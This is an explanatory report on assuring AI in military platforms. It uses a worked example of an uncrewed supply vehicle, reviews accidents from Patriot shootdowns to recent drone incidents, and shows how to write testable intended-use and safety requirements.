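# Assuring AI in Weapons and Defence Platforms: Testing Against Intended Use and Protecting People and Equipment Nearby

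## What it means to assure military AI

Armed forces now put artificial intelligence (AI) into aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and weapons. When some of these machines fail, they can kill or injure the people working beside them. Assurance means establishing whether anyone should rely on such a machine, and for what. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the Pentagon's AI office, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, operating within its defined scope, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks".

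Confidence in a military AI system has to rest on evidence, and it lapses when someone uses the system outside its scope. Scientists at Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, stress in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) that this confidence is not a guarantee. Some of the evidence concerns how a team built the system, and some comes from testing it. Dstl also wants negative evidence, so testers should try to make the system misbehave, and a team that finds no faults has probably not looked hard enough.

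### An uncrewed supply vehicle

Suppose an army buys an uncrewed supply vehicle that drives itself between a depot and a forward base, passing soldiers on foot and parked fuel tankers. A learned detector, which is software trained on labelled images, finds people and obstacles, and the driving software brakes or steers based on the detector's output. The army runs 20 of these vehicles, and each meets a person in its path 50 times a day, so the fleet has 1,000 encounters a day, or 365,000 a year.

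Fleet size matters because of what Dstl calls risk exposure, which grows with the number of systems in service and the time they spend in use. If the detector misses one person in 10,000, a single vehicle would miss someone about once every 200 days, and the fleet about once every ten days. A month's trial of one vehicle would most likely show no misses. Not every miss ends in a collision, but the army would need far more confidence in the fleet than in one prototype running the same software.

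The vehicle's intended use is the written statement of what it is for, who operates it, where, and under what conditions and limits. Its operating envelope, often called the operational design domain, is the range of conditions in which it has to work: the places, weather, speeds, people present and threats.

The vehicle is both AI-enabled and autonomous, two terms people often confuse. An AI-enabled system runs wholly or partly on AI, whether or not it acts without a human. One example is a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage for an analyst. An autonomous system has authority to decide and act without human intervention. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing autonomy as delegating a task to a machine and AI as one means of getting the task done. Testers can therefore score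 the vehicle's detector by itself, for instance by the share of people it finds, but they have to judge the vehicle by how well it performs its mission.

### Safety and effectiveness

A hazard is a condition that could lead to death, injury or loss of equipment. A mishap is an unplanned event in which that harm happens. If the detector tends to miss people in wet ponchos, that is a hazard, and running over a soldier wearing one is a mishap. Risk combines how severe a mishap would be and how likely it is.

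MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, strictly defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) reproduces this definition. No weapon could meet it literally, and neither could an ordinary lorry. The US standard's working definition of system safety is looser and requires acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. British policy starts from the looser idea. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive known as JSP 936, defines safe as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm".

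Someone then has to decide which harm is unacceptable, and for a weapon that depends on its intended use. A missile that destroys an enemy radar has worked as intended, but the same missile exploding over its own launch crew is a mishap, even though the warhead worked perfectly both times. A statement of what the weapon is for, against whom and where distinguishes the two cases. "A safe weapon" therefore means one that is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Ministry of Defence accordingly separates harmful effects from intended military effects, but it still scrutinises the intended ones. It counts the targets of military action among the people whose treatment a project team must assess, and it wants teams to show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider negative impact.

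Effectiveness is the degree to which a system achieves its mission. A system can be effective without being safe, and the reverse. For example, a supply vehicle that never leaves the depot injures nobody but makes no deliveries. One that brakes for shadows will hit fewer people, but it may leave the base short of fuel, and if it stops on a road under fire, it endangers whoever has to recover it. Testers who measure only safety or only effectiveness can easily pass a system that should not be fielded.

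The European Defence Agency also distinguishes between safety-critical items, whose failure could cause severe harm, and mission-critical ones, whose failure could lose the mission. It classes an aircraft's ability to survive enemy attack as mission-critical because safety deals with accidents and survivability with deliberate threats. That division works less well for learned software. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical reliability without realising that a malicious sensor input could make it manoeuvre dangerously. Similarly, an enemy could harm a friendly soldier on foot by painting a pattern on a roadside wall that throws off the supply vehicle's detector. The safety team should be responsible for that problem even if another office handles enemy threats.

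### Who and what stands nearby

According to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a reference page on US defence acquisition, MIL-STD-882E requires the search for hazards to consider personnel, infrastructure, defence systems, the public and the environment. The Department of Defense guidebook warns specifically that failures of autonomous systems could kill or injure service members, allies or bystanders, and destroy military assets or other property. Testers, maintainers and operators face this risk most often because they are in regular contact with the machine.

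The supply vehicle's remote supervisor is probably the safest person involved. A mechanic reaching into a wheel arch while the software is live, the loaders at the depot and the infantry on the road are all in more danger. The infantry may never have been briefed on what the vehicle does when it detects them, and civilians certainly have not. Parked tankers, other vehicles, buildings and ammunition stores are also at risk. A bump at walking pace that would dent a lorry could start a fire beside a fuel tanker, so the severity of a failure depends on the surroundings as well as the machine.

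The Department of Defense acknowledges that accidents with its systems already kill several people and cost millions of dollars in lost assets every year, even with highly trained operators. Automated systems have also caused accidents.

### Why learned components break older practice

Engineers traditionally assure software by tracing requirements through to code. They write what the whole system must do, then what the software must do, then low-level requirements for how the software will do it, and finally the code, linking every item to the ones above and below. Suppose a programmer had written the supply vehicle's braking rule by hand, so that the vehicle brakes if an object is in its path and within 15 metres. An inspector could find that line of code, see which requirement it serves, and test it at 14, 15 and 16 metres.

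A learned detector has no such line for a person. Its logic comes from patterns in the training data, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI, contrasts this with conventional software. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the detector's outputs match the labels on the example images, and no single number stands for "person". The Ministry of Defence accepts that traceability often disappears for low-level requirements, which makes it difficult to confirm that the software meets its requirements.

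Training data fill in for some of the missing requirements. Dstl describes them as a partial expression of what the developer wants, such as which images should count as a person. The written requirement to stop for people covers a soldier lying in the road. But if almost none of the training images show anyone lying down, the developer has in effect left that soldier out of the specification, and inspecting the code will not reveal the omission. A detector can also learn the wrong cue. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that stops a vehicle whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. This component would pass every test in which the only red objects were stop signs.

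Test results for one trained model do not automatically apply to a retrained version, because two training runs on the same inputs can produce different models, as the Department of Defense warns its operational testers. An update can also damage what the old model did well, so the Ministry of Defence requires teams to test existing behaviours along with new ones after each update. Even an unchanged model may behave differently on new hardware. Dstl notes that the onboard computer may store numbers less precisely than the training computer, and advises fresh tests after any change to data, algorithm or hardware.

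To replace the lost trace, the Ministry of Defence asks teams to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement. It also argues that testers can establish the overall level of risk even when nobody can explain an individual decision. That seems right, but the assurance case then depends on how well the test conditions match the conditions of use. The US Department of Defense estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, people and threats facing an autonomous system could easily number in the billions or trillions. The Ministry of Defence accepts that the gaps in assurance will be too great in some applications, and its policy forbids the use of AI in them.

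The break with older practice is partly a matter of degree. The Department of Defense points out that large hand-written programs can also be impossible to analyse fully. Testing is also more mature for some learned systems than for others. The supply vehicle's detector learns from labelled examples (supervised learning), which the Department considers the most mature area for operational testing. The manual, as issued in December 2024, leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature.

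### Taking away the operator

In a crewed vehicle, the driver is a separate layer of protection. Suppose again that the detector misses one person in 10,000, and that a driver would catch nine of every ten misses. Together they would fail once in 100,000 encounters, or once every 100 days for the fleet. Without the driver, the same software would fail once every ten days. The tenfold gain from having a driver assumes that the driver and the detector fail independently. The real gain would be smaller, because fog impairs both, and a bored driver watching a machine that is nearly always right will catch fewer misses than an alert one.

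Drivers also do things that no requirement mentions, such as slowing down near a group of tired soldiers or stopping to ask why a gate is open. The Department of Defense calls transferring this safety knowledge into a design a massive undertaking, and notes that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Britain's Ministry of Defence holds that humans still remain accountable throughout, and it requires a project's chain of command to name who is accountable for each contribution, including the correctness of the training data.

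### Terms for the work itself

| Term | Meaning | For the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Level of rigour | The depth of analysis and testing that a software function must receive, which depends on the harm it could do and the control it has | Higher for braking than for the cargo display |
| Developmental testing | Testing while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check it against its specification | Engineers pull dummies across a test track |
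| Operational testing | Testing by representative users in realistic conditions, to judge whether the system works for its mission | A logistics unit runs real deliveries at night and in dust |
| Independent test data set | Test data that the developer never sees and that share no instance with the data used to build the model | Images from a road the developer has never filmed |
| Runtime assurance | A separately verified monitor that watches the system in operation and takes over or stops it before it crosses a safety limit | A simple range sensor that cuts the drive when anything comes too close |
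| Hazard area | The space around a system in which a failure could hurt people or damage equipment | The ground the vehicle could reach before it stops |
| Safety case (often "assurance case" in US documents) | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The argument for letting the vehicle onto a road that soldiers share |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after protective measures, which a named authority must accept | The chance of hitting someone with every measure working |

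### Who does what

In the United States, the programme manager, who runs the purchase of a system, has the first duty. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a set of industry conference slides, quotes Defense Department policy that required the manager to eliminate hazards where possible and manage the risk from the rest. Government developmental testers look for faults during the build. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategies of certain major programmes and advises on others under oversight. Operational test agencies then plan and run trials with representative users. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these agencies. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the director as the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on such testing. Officials designated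 in the department's acquisition instructions accept the remaining risk, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

Autonomous weapons face two more reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The supply vehicle carries no weapon and would escape both, although the Department of Defense recommends applying the same testing principles to every autonomous system. (The department has since begun issuing manuals as the Department of War, as Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reported.)

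The UK's AI-specific rules for defence are in JSP 936, which applies alongside the existing safety standards. Each major budget-holding organisation in defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance to the Ministry of Defence's second most senior civil servant. Who approves a project depends on its residual ethical risk. The organisation itself approves projects with minor or moderate risk, a defence-wide committee approves those with major risk, and the same civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers approve those with severe or critical risk. The Military Aviation Authority regulates air safety separately. The ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan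 how they will.

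## How automated and autonomous systems have harmed people and equipment nearby

The best-documented accidents with automated weapons happened in 2003 and 2007, and none of them involved machine learning. For most of the recent cases, either the published cause is conventional software or human procedure, or no firm cause has been published. In this small record, learned components have caused little of the harm. The older accidents are still useful because a machine that moves or fires by itself can hurt people in much the same ways whether programmers wrote its rules or training produced them.

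### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies each track, and a small crew in a van decides whether to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. It could, however, defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

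On 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

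The RAF board named eight contributory factors, most of them outside the software. The classification criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The board thought that if they had held their fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

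Ten days later, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

The first error in both shootdowns came from conventional software. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by a US Army Research Laboratory scientist, gives the fullest account of why nobody caught it. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and crew training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Hawley warns against blaming the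 crews too much, because the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they did.

US Patriot units were effective against missiles but unsafe for friendly aircraft. They made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements hit their own side. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, though the rate must have been higher among aircraft that came within a battery's reach. Because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a classifier could be right about almost every aircraft and still produce an intolerable share of wrong shots. The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were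 defending and none of those missiles did any damage.

### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, a South African air defence battery was firing eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns at ground targets at the Lohatla training centre. The guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. Each was in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, until it pointed along the row, and fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The shots killed nine soldiers and injured 15, according to the defence minister in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

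A board of inquiry found that the fault was mechanical, though early commentators had suspected software, partly because the gun also had a computer-controlled mode. In *Lekota*, Semono (2008) reported that the link had broken between the lever that selects hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type turned out to have sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

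The police agreed with the board that neither software nor negligence was to blame. Richard Young, who ran the defence technology firm CCII, disagreed. He told Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, that the gun seemed to have lacked end-stops, which keep it from turning outside its permitted arc and cut its power if it starts to. In an earlier article on the South African news site ITWeb, Young recalled seeing such a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. He also said the manufacturer had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control, and that South Africa had automated it anyway, without the manufacturer's help.

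The sheared pins are strong physical evidence for the board's explanation of why the gun moved, but they do not explain why it kept moving. As Young points out, the end-stops should have halted it whatever set it moving. The accident may well have had both a mechanical cause, a broken part that started the swing, and a procedural one, a missing safeguard that let it continue. If so, software need not have played any part.

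### US Navy drone boats, 2025

The US Navy wants fleets of small uncrewed boats that can move in swarms without a human steering each one. In July 2025, one of these boats stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the boats' makers as two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described it as apparently the first high-profile accident between two drone vessels.

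In an earlier accident, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain overboard. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention. A participant had accidentally sent a command that started the drone's engine.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that commanded them. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. No published evidence connects either accident to a learned component, and a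 faulty link between two companies' programs could have caused both accidents without any learned component.

### The YFQ-42A crash, April 2026

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is building to fly alongside crewed US fighters and take direction from their pilots. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. The company's spokesman credited this to procedures and safeguards working as intended, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*.

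General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the mishap to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". An autopilot needs both figures because they affect how strongly the aircraft responds to its controls. If they are wrong, a command that should lift the nose gently can lift it too far or hardly at all. The company has not published how the miscalculation arose or what the aircraft did in its last seconds. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, company president David Alexander traced the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

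On the published evidence, conventional flight-control software was at fault in the YFQ-42A crash. The autopilot, which handles the basics of flying, is separate from the mission software often called the "AI pilot", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). Two other companies, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, are developing that mission software. A joint review by the company and the Air Force approved a software fix, and flights resumed by 21 May. The Air Force colonel in charge of the programme described the crash as "failing forward". Such risks are reasonable in testing as long as the ground under the flight path is empty.

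### Shield AI's V-BAT, May 2026

The V-BAT, a military drone with a propeller at its tail, takes off and lands vertically, so it can operate from a ship's deck. On 12 May 2026, during a Shield AI training exercise on a boat off Texas, a V-BAT's propeller caught a Romanian naval officer's hand, severing two of her fingers and fracturing a third. *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a Reuters investigation by Jeans published that June, reported that surgeons operated twice to reattach the severed fingers and that her condition then worsened.

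Shield AI said the injury resulted from "a violation of established safety procedures, not from a product defect", but did not say which procedures. Romania's defence ministry was still investigating and said it was too early to assign fault. No one has published evidence that AI played a part in the injury.

The company's account leaves out an earlier test in which a V-BAT partly severed a US Navy official's fingers. Shield AI responded to that accident with new landing gear and warning stickers near the propeller. Two such injuries suggest that the design relied too heavily on people keeping their hands away from the propeller, and that a broken rule is probably not the whole explanation.

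Jeans also reported on a July 2025 test in which software may have been more directly at fault. Two Shield AI employees, one of whom had brought his young son, flew a Cessna near a V-BAT to test the drone's new ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. The drone failed to detect the Cessna, and they had to steer away.

### A drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Its operators had programmed it to fly to that station. Once close, it selected its own aim point, most likely the propane tanks that its software had been trained to recognise, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded short of its target, according to The Insider's account of the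 same reporting.

The evidence that this drone operated autonomously comes from wreckage. Meduza (2026) reported that Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators found that it and others like it carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but weaker evidence of how the software chose its aim point. All the analysis also comes from the side under attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues more generally that nobody can verify afterwards what a drone flying without a link saw or targeted.

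Of these cases, this one comes closest to a learned system killing bystanders, though the fault may not lie in the learned part. The drone failed to fly round a wall, which is a separate task from recognising a propane tank. People also bear much of the responsibility, because they aimed an explosive drone at a petrol station in a city. If it had hit the tanks as intended, it might have killed more people.

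### Six types of failure

These accidents involve six types of failure, and most of them involve more than one.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Software puts an object in the wrong class, or misses it | Both Patriot shootdowns; the V-BAT that did not detect the Cessna |
| Unexpected motion | The machine moves when or where people nearby do not expect it | The Lohatla gun; the drone boat under tow |
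| Lost or stale commands | An instruction or report arrives late, by mistake or not at all | Both drone boat accidents, on the account of Reuters' source |
| Wrong model of its own state | The control software works from a false weight, position, speed or mode | The YFQ-42A |
| People too close | Someone is within reach of a dangerous part or in the line of fire | The V-BAT injuries; the gun crews at Lohatla |
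| Too much trust | Operators accept the machine's output without checking it | Both Patriot shootdowns |

The published evidence does not show whether the Zaporizhzhia drone failed to detect the building, miscalculated its own position or could not turn in time, so the incident cannot be placed in any row with confidence.

### Signs before the accident

Wrong classification usually appears first as harmless errors. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who travelled with Patriot batteries during the 2003 war, told CBS News that operators were seeing ballistic missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. The IFF system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. In the supply vehicle's logs, such errors might appear as braking for no reason, or as a "person" label that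 flickers on and off as a soldier walks past. Some errors can be found by checking documents, and anyone who had compared Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles with the normal approach to a friendly airbase could have seen that the two overlapped.

Before a machine makes a large unexpected movement, it may make small ones, or its parts may show wear. If Young's recollection is right, gunners had seen this type of gun swing out of control years before Lohatla. An inspection could have found the sheared pins in ten guns. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired between 500 and 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble, so a successful day of firing was poor evidence of whether a part was wearing out. The Lohatla gun also failed just after a repair, when the crews beside it had no reason to expect it to behave differently.

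Message logs can reveal lost and stale commands by showing gaps, late acknowledgements and commands that the machine carried out after the situation had changed. If the supply vehicle is travelling at 8 metres per second and its supervisor's screen is two seconds behind, the vehicle is 16 metres further on than the screen shows, and a command to proceed may reach it after a soldier has stepped into the road. Testers can deliberately delay or drop messages and watch what the vehicle does. They should look particularly closely at the connections between different companies' software, where the drone boats reportedly went wrong. A boat that stops for no visible reason is also a warning sign, because other boats may still be moving as though it were under way.

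When software has the wrong information about its machine's state, the machine doesn't respond as the software predicts. Suppose the supply vehicle can brake at 4 metres per second squared when empty, so it stops from 8 metres per second in 8 metres. If a load doubles its mass and the brakes deliver the same force, it needs 16 metres. Software that still treats the vehicle as empty might start braking 10 metres from a soldier, and the vehicle would hit him at nearly 5 metres per second. A short braking check at the depot gate would expose the error. On an aircraft, much of the checking of predicted against actual response has to happen in the air, where there is less time to react to a mismatch, so engineers should do as much of it as possible on the ground.

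Near misses and minor injuries show that people are getting too close. The earlier V-BAT injury was a clear warning. Most warnings are less obvious, such as a loader leaning across a wheel because the proper route is slow. Observers therefore need to record where people actually stand and reach, which may differ from the positions in the manual. The danger at Lohatla was visible in the layout, because the guns stood in a row and a quarter turn would point any of them at the neighbouring crews.

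Too much trust is difficult to notice because a crew that accepts every output looks efficient until the machine is wrong. The RAF board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats and not on identifying false alarms. Testers can measure excessive trust by recording how often operators reject an output that the testers know to be false. If testers mix 20 false alarms into a day's exercise and the crew accepts 18, the human check is adding very little. Questionnaires are a poor substitute because operators who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know", as Hawley puts it. He found that Army testers still treated soldiers' performance as secondary after the war. In a later operational test of revised Patriot software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent.

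### What the accident record leaves out

A team analysing a new design can use these accidents to decide which hazards to look for. There are too few of them, spread over 23 years and very different machines, to calculate a failure rate for military AI.

Much of the detail is secret. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and even with access to the evidence, the board often had too little data to determine exact causes. South Africa completed its Lohatla report but withheld it from the public as too sensitive. A later defence minister told parliament that the head of the armed forces would brief her on the findings in person if she asked, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

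Published accounts also disagree on basic facts. The RAF board found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the crew could have questioned the classification in a minute but could have done little more than accept it in ten seconds. The day after the Lohatla accident, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun had fired hundreds of shells. The minister's figure was 15 to 20, and Engelbrecht later gave eight. Within a week, Jim O'Halloran, a specialist at the defence publisher Jane's, had suggested that a jammed shell set off the ammunition and spun the turret, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). The Lohatla board also found a mechanical fault, but in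 a different part.

Public information about the recent cases comes mostly from manufacturers, anonymous insiders and one side in a war, all of whom may have reasons to slant their accounts. Jacob Miller, a former Shield AI product manager, alleges in a whistleblower complaint that the company falsified or removed data in its reports on V-BAT mishaps. Shield AI says his claims lack merit. If Miller is right, even a customer who read every report would have had too favourable a view of the mishaps.

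Incident databases do not solve the problem, because they apply the term AI broadly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), an article about the shootdowns, under two AI incidents, although Patriot's classifier was conventional software. The OECD's *Romanian Naval Officer Severely Injured by Shield AI V-BAT Drone* (2026), a machine-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, includes the propeller injury on the grounds that the V-BAT operates at least partly autonomously. Counting such entries would overstate the danger of learned software, while secrecy and unreported near misses lower the count by an unknown amount.

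The most serious gap is the lack of any count of safe operation to compare with the failures. The V-BAT comes closest to having one. Jeans reported that crashes had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded drones in Shield AI's own fleet within 18 months. The company replied that its customers had reported only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025, and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Both crash figures could be true, because they cover different fleets. If the 18,000 hours include the company's own flying, its fleet must have crashed at least once every 360 hours on average. The real rate is probably higher, because the hours go back to 2019 while the crashes cover only 18 months. But many of those flights were tests, in which engineers may have pushed the drone hard, so the rate for an ordinary customer could be far lower. A buyer would need the hours flown by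 each fleet with each software version to calculate that rate, and Shield AI has not published them.

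## Stating the intended use so that it can be tested

A failure rate means little until someone has written down what counts as a failure, and in what conditions. If the army's first description of its supply vehicle said only that "the vehicle will deliver supplies safely to the forward base in all conditions," two testers could watch the same trial and disagree about the result. When the vehicle waits ten minutes for a dust storm to pass, one might record a safe response and the other a late delivery. The army has to settle such questions in the intended-use statement before the trial, because afterwards everyone has a stake in the answer.

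### From a vague purpose to a written statement

The dangers differ from task to task, so it helps to start by dividing the job into tasks. The supply vehicle has to drive on the open road, pass soldiers on foot and parked tankers, and wait while people unload it. A vehicle that drives well on the open road could still crush someone by creeping forward while they unload it.

The statement of intended use needs to name the users for each task and their level of training. For the supply vehicles, one supervisor with three days' training might watch four vehicles on a screen, while loaders and mechanics get an hour's briefing. The statement should also list the errors that the supervisor has to catch, and how quickly. The US Army did not do this for Patriot's crews. A supply vehicle's video may arrive two seconds late, so the supervisor cannot be relied on to stop it from hitting someone, but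 can still choose another route or send help.

The operating envelope needs measurable limits so that it can be tested, such as "a person is visible from at least 30 metres" rather than "good visibility". The 30 metres is based on the distance the vehicle needs to stop safely. If the software takes up to one second to recognise a person and apply the brakes, a vehicle moving at 8 metres per second travels up to 8 metres in that time. When fully loaded, it needs another 16 metres to stop. Leaving a 2-metre gap in front of the person brings the total to 26 metres, which is within the 30-metre limit.

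If fog cuts visibility to 20 metres, the vehicle has to slow down. At 6 metres per second, it needs 6 metres to react and 9 to brake, which comes to 17 metres with the 2-metre gap. The limits on speed, load and visibility therefore depend on each other, and a statement that lists them separately would permit unsafe combinations. The vehicle or its supervisor also needs a way to tell when conditions have crossed a limit.

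The statement should describe people and equipment nearby as testers will actually find them. On this road, that means soldiers in packs and wet ponchos, some of them lying down; mechanics crouching beside wheels; and civilians, including children. Parked tankers need their own entry, with a minimum clearance. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles did not account for the many friendly aircraft flying around the battery.

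Prohibited uses are those the army forbids, such as carrying passengers or towing. Foreseeable misuse is what people can be expected to do despite the rules. After a 20-kilometre march, soldiers will climb onto a flatbed going their way. Others will drape camouflage netting over a sensor, or step in front of the vehicle to see whether it stops. A supervisor who has cleared 30 needless stops in one shift may clear the next without looking. A written ban will not prevent much of this misuse, so designers should make the vehicle tolerate as much of it as they can, and testers should try the rest.

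The vehicle will sometimes leave its envelope, for example when dust rises halfway along the road. "Fail safe" is too vague an instruction because stopping is safe in the depot yard but perhaps not on a road under fire, and certainly not beside a burning tanker. A testable rule might require the vehicle to slow to walking pace when visibility falls below the limit, alert the supervisor within five seconds and pull in at the next marked stopping place. Testers can check this by raising dust and timing the response.

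### A bad requirement and a better one

A hurried author might write: "The vehicle shall reliably detect and avoid people." Nobody could fail a vehicle on that wording, because it gives no speed, no distance and no rate. It also sets a standard for detection, when what matters to a soldier on the road is whether the vehicle stops. A better version would read:

> On the marked supply route, by day or night, with any load up to 4 tonnes, the vehicle shall travel at no more than 8 metres per second. It shall stop at least 2 metres short of any person in its path who is visible from 30 metres, whether standing, crouching or lying down. It may fail to do so in no more than one encounter in 100,000. The army shall have 95% confidence in that figure before the vehicle uses a road that soldiers also use.

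The fleet meets people in its path 365,000 times a year, so the requirement allows between three and four failures a year. Some of those will be harmless, because the vehicle stops 1 metre away or the person jumps clear. The army has to decide whether that number is acceptable. If it is too high, the army can set a stricter target, but showing that the vehicle meets it will take more trials.

Even the better version has holes. A vehicle could meet the overall rate while missing one in every 100 people lying down, if only one encounter in 2,000 involves someone lying down. Those misses would come to one in 200,000 encounters, half of what the requirement permits. The army should therefore set a separate target for any group that the detector might treat worse. The requirement also does not cover someone who steps out from behind a tanker 5 metres ahead, and a vehicle that never leaves the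 depot would satisfy it perfectly. Each task needs a safety target and a delivery target, which with invented figures might look like this:

| Task | Safety target | Delivery target |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the open road | Stops less than 2 metres from a person in no more than one encounter in 100,000 | Finishes 95 trips in 100 within 90 minutes |
| Pass soldiers on foot | Exceeds 2 metres per second within 5 metres of anyone in no more than one pass in 10,000 | Passes a column of 30 soldiers within three minutes |
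| Pass parked tankers | Comes within 3 metres of a tanker in no more than one pass in 100,000 | Stops needlessly in no more than one pass in 50 |
| Wait while people unload | Moves with anyone inside 3 metres in no more than one unloading in a million | Leaves within a minute of the loaders standing clear |

At 2 metres per second the loaded vehicle needs only 3 metres to react and stop, which is why the second row has such a low speed.

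### What the published standards require

The simplest published test is whether materiel is "safe when used as intended". The US Army Aviation and Missile Command's safety office certifies this, according to a webinar notice from DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for defence systems. The notice adds that the techniques and criteria behind this judgement need adapting as new technologies arrive, and the webinar dealt with AI in particular.

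This test is only as strict as the statement of intended use it is based on. Almost any machine could pass if its manufacturer wrote that nobody will stand within 50 metres of it. Somebody outside the manufacturer, preferably from a unit that will use the machine, has to compare the statement with how soldiers work.

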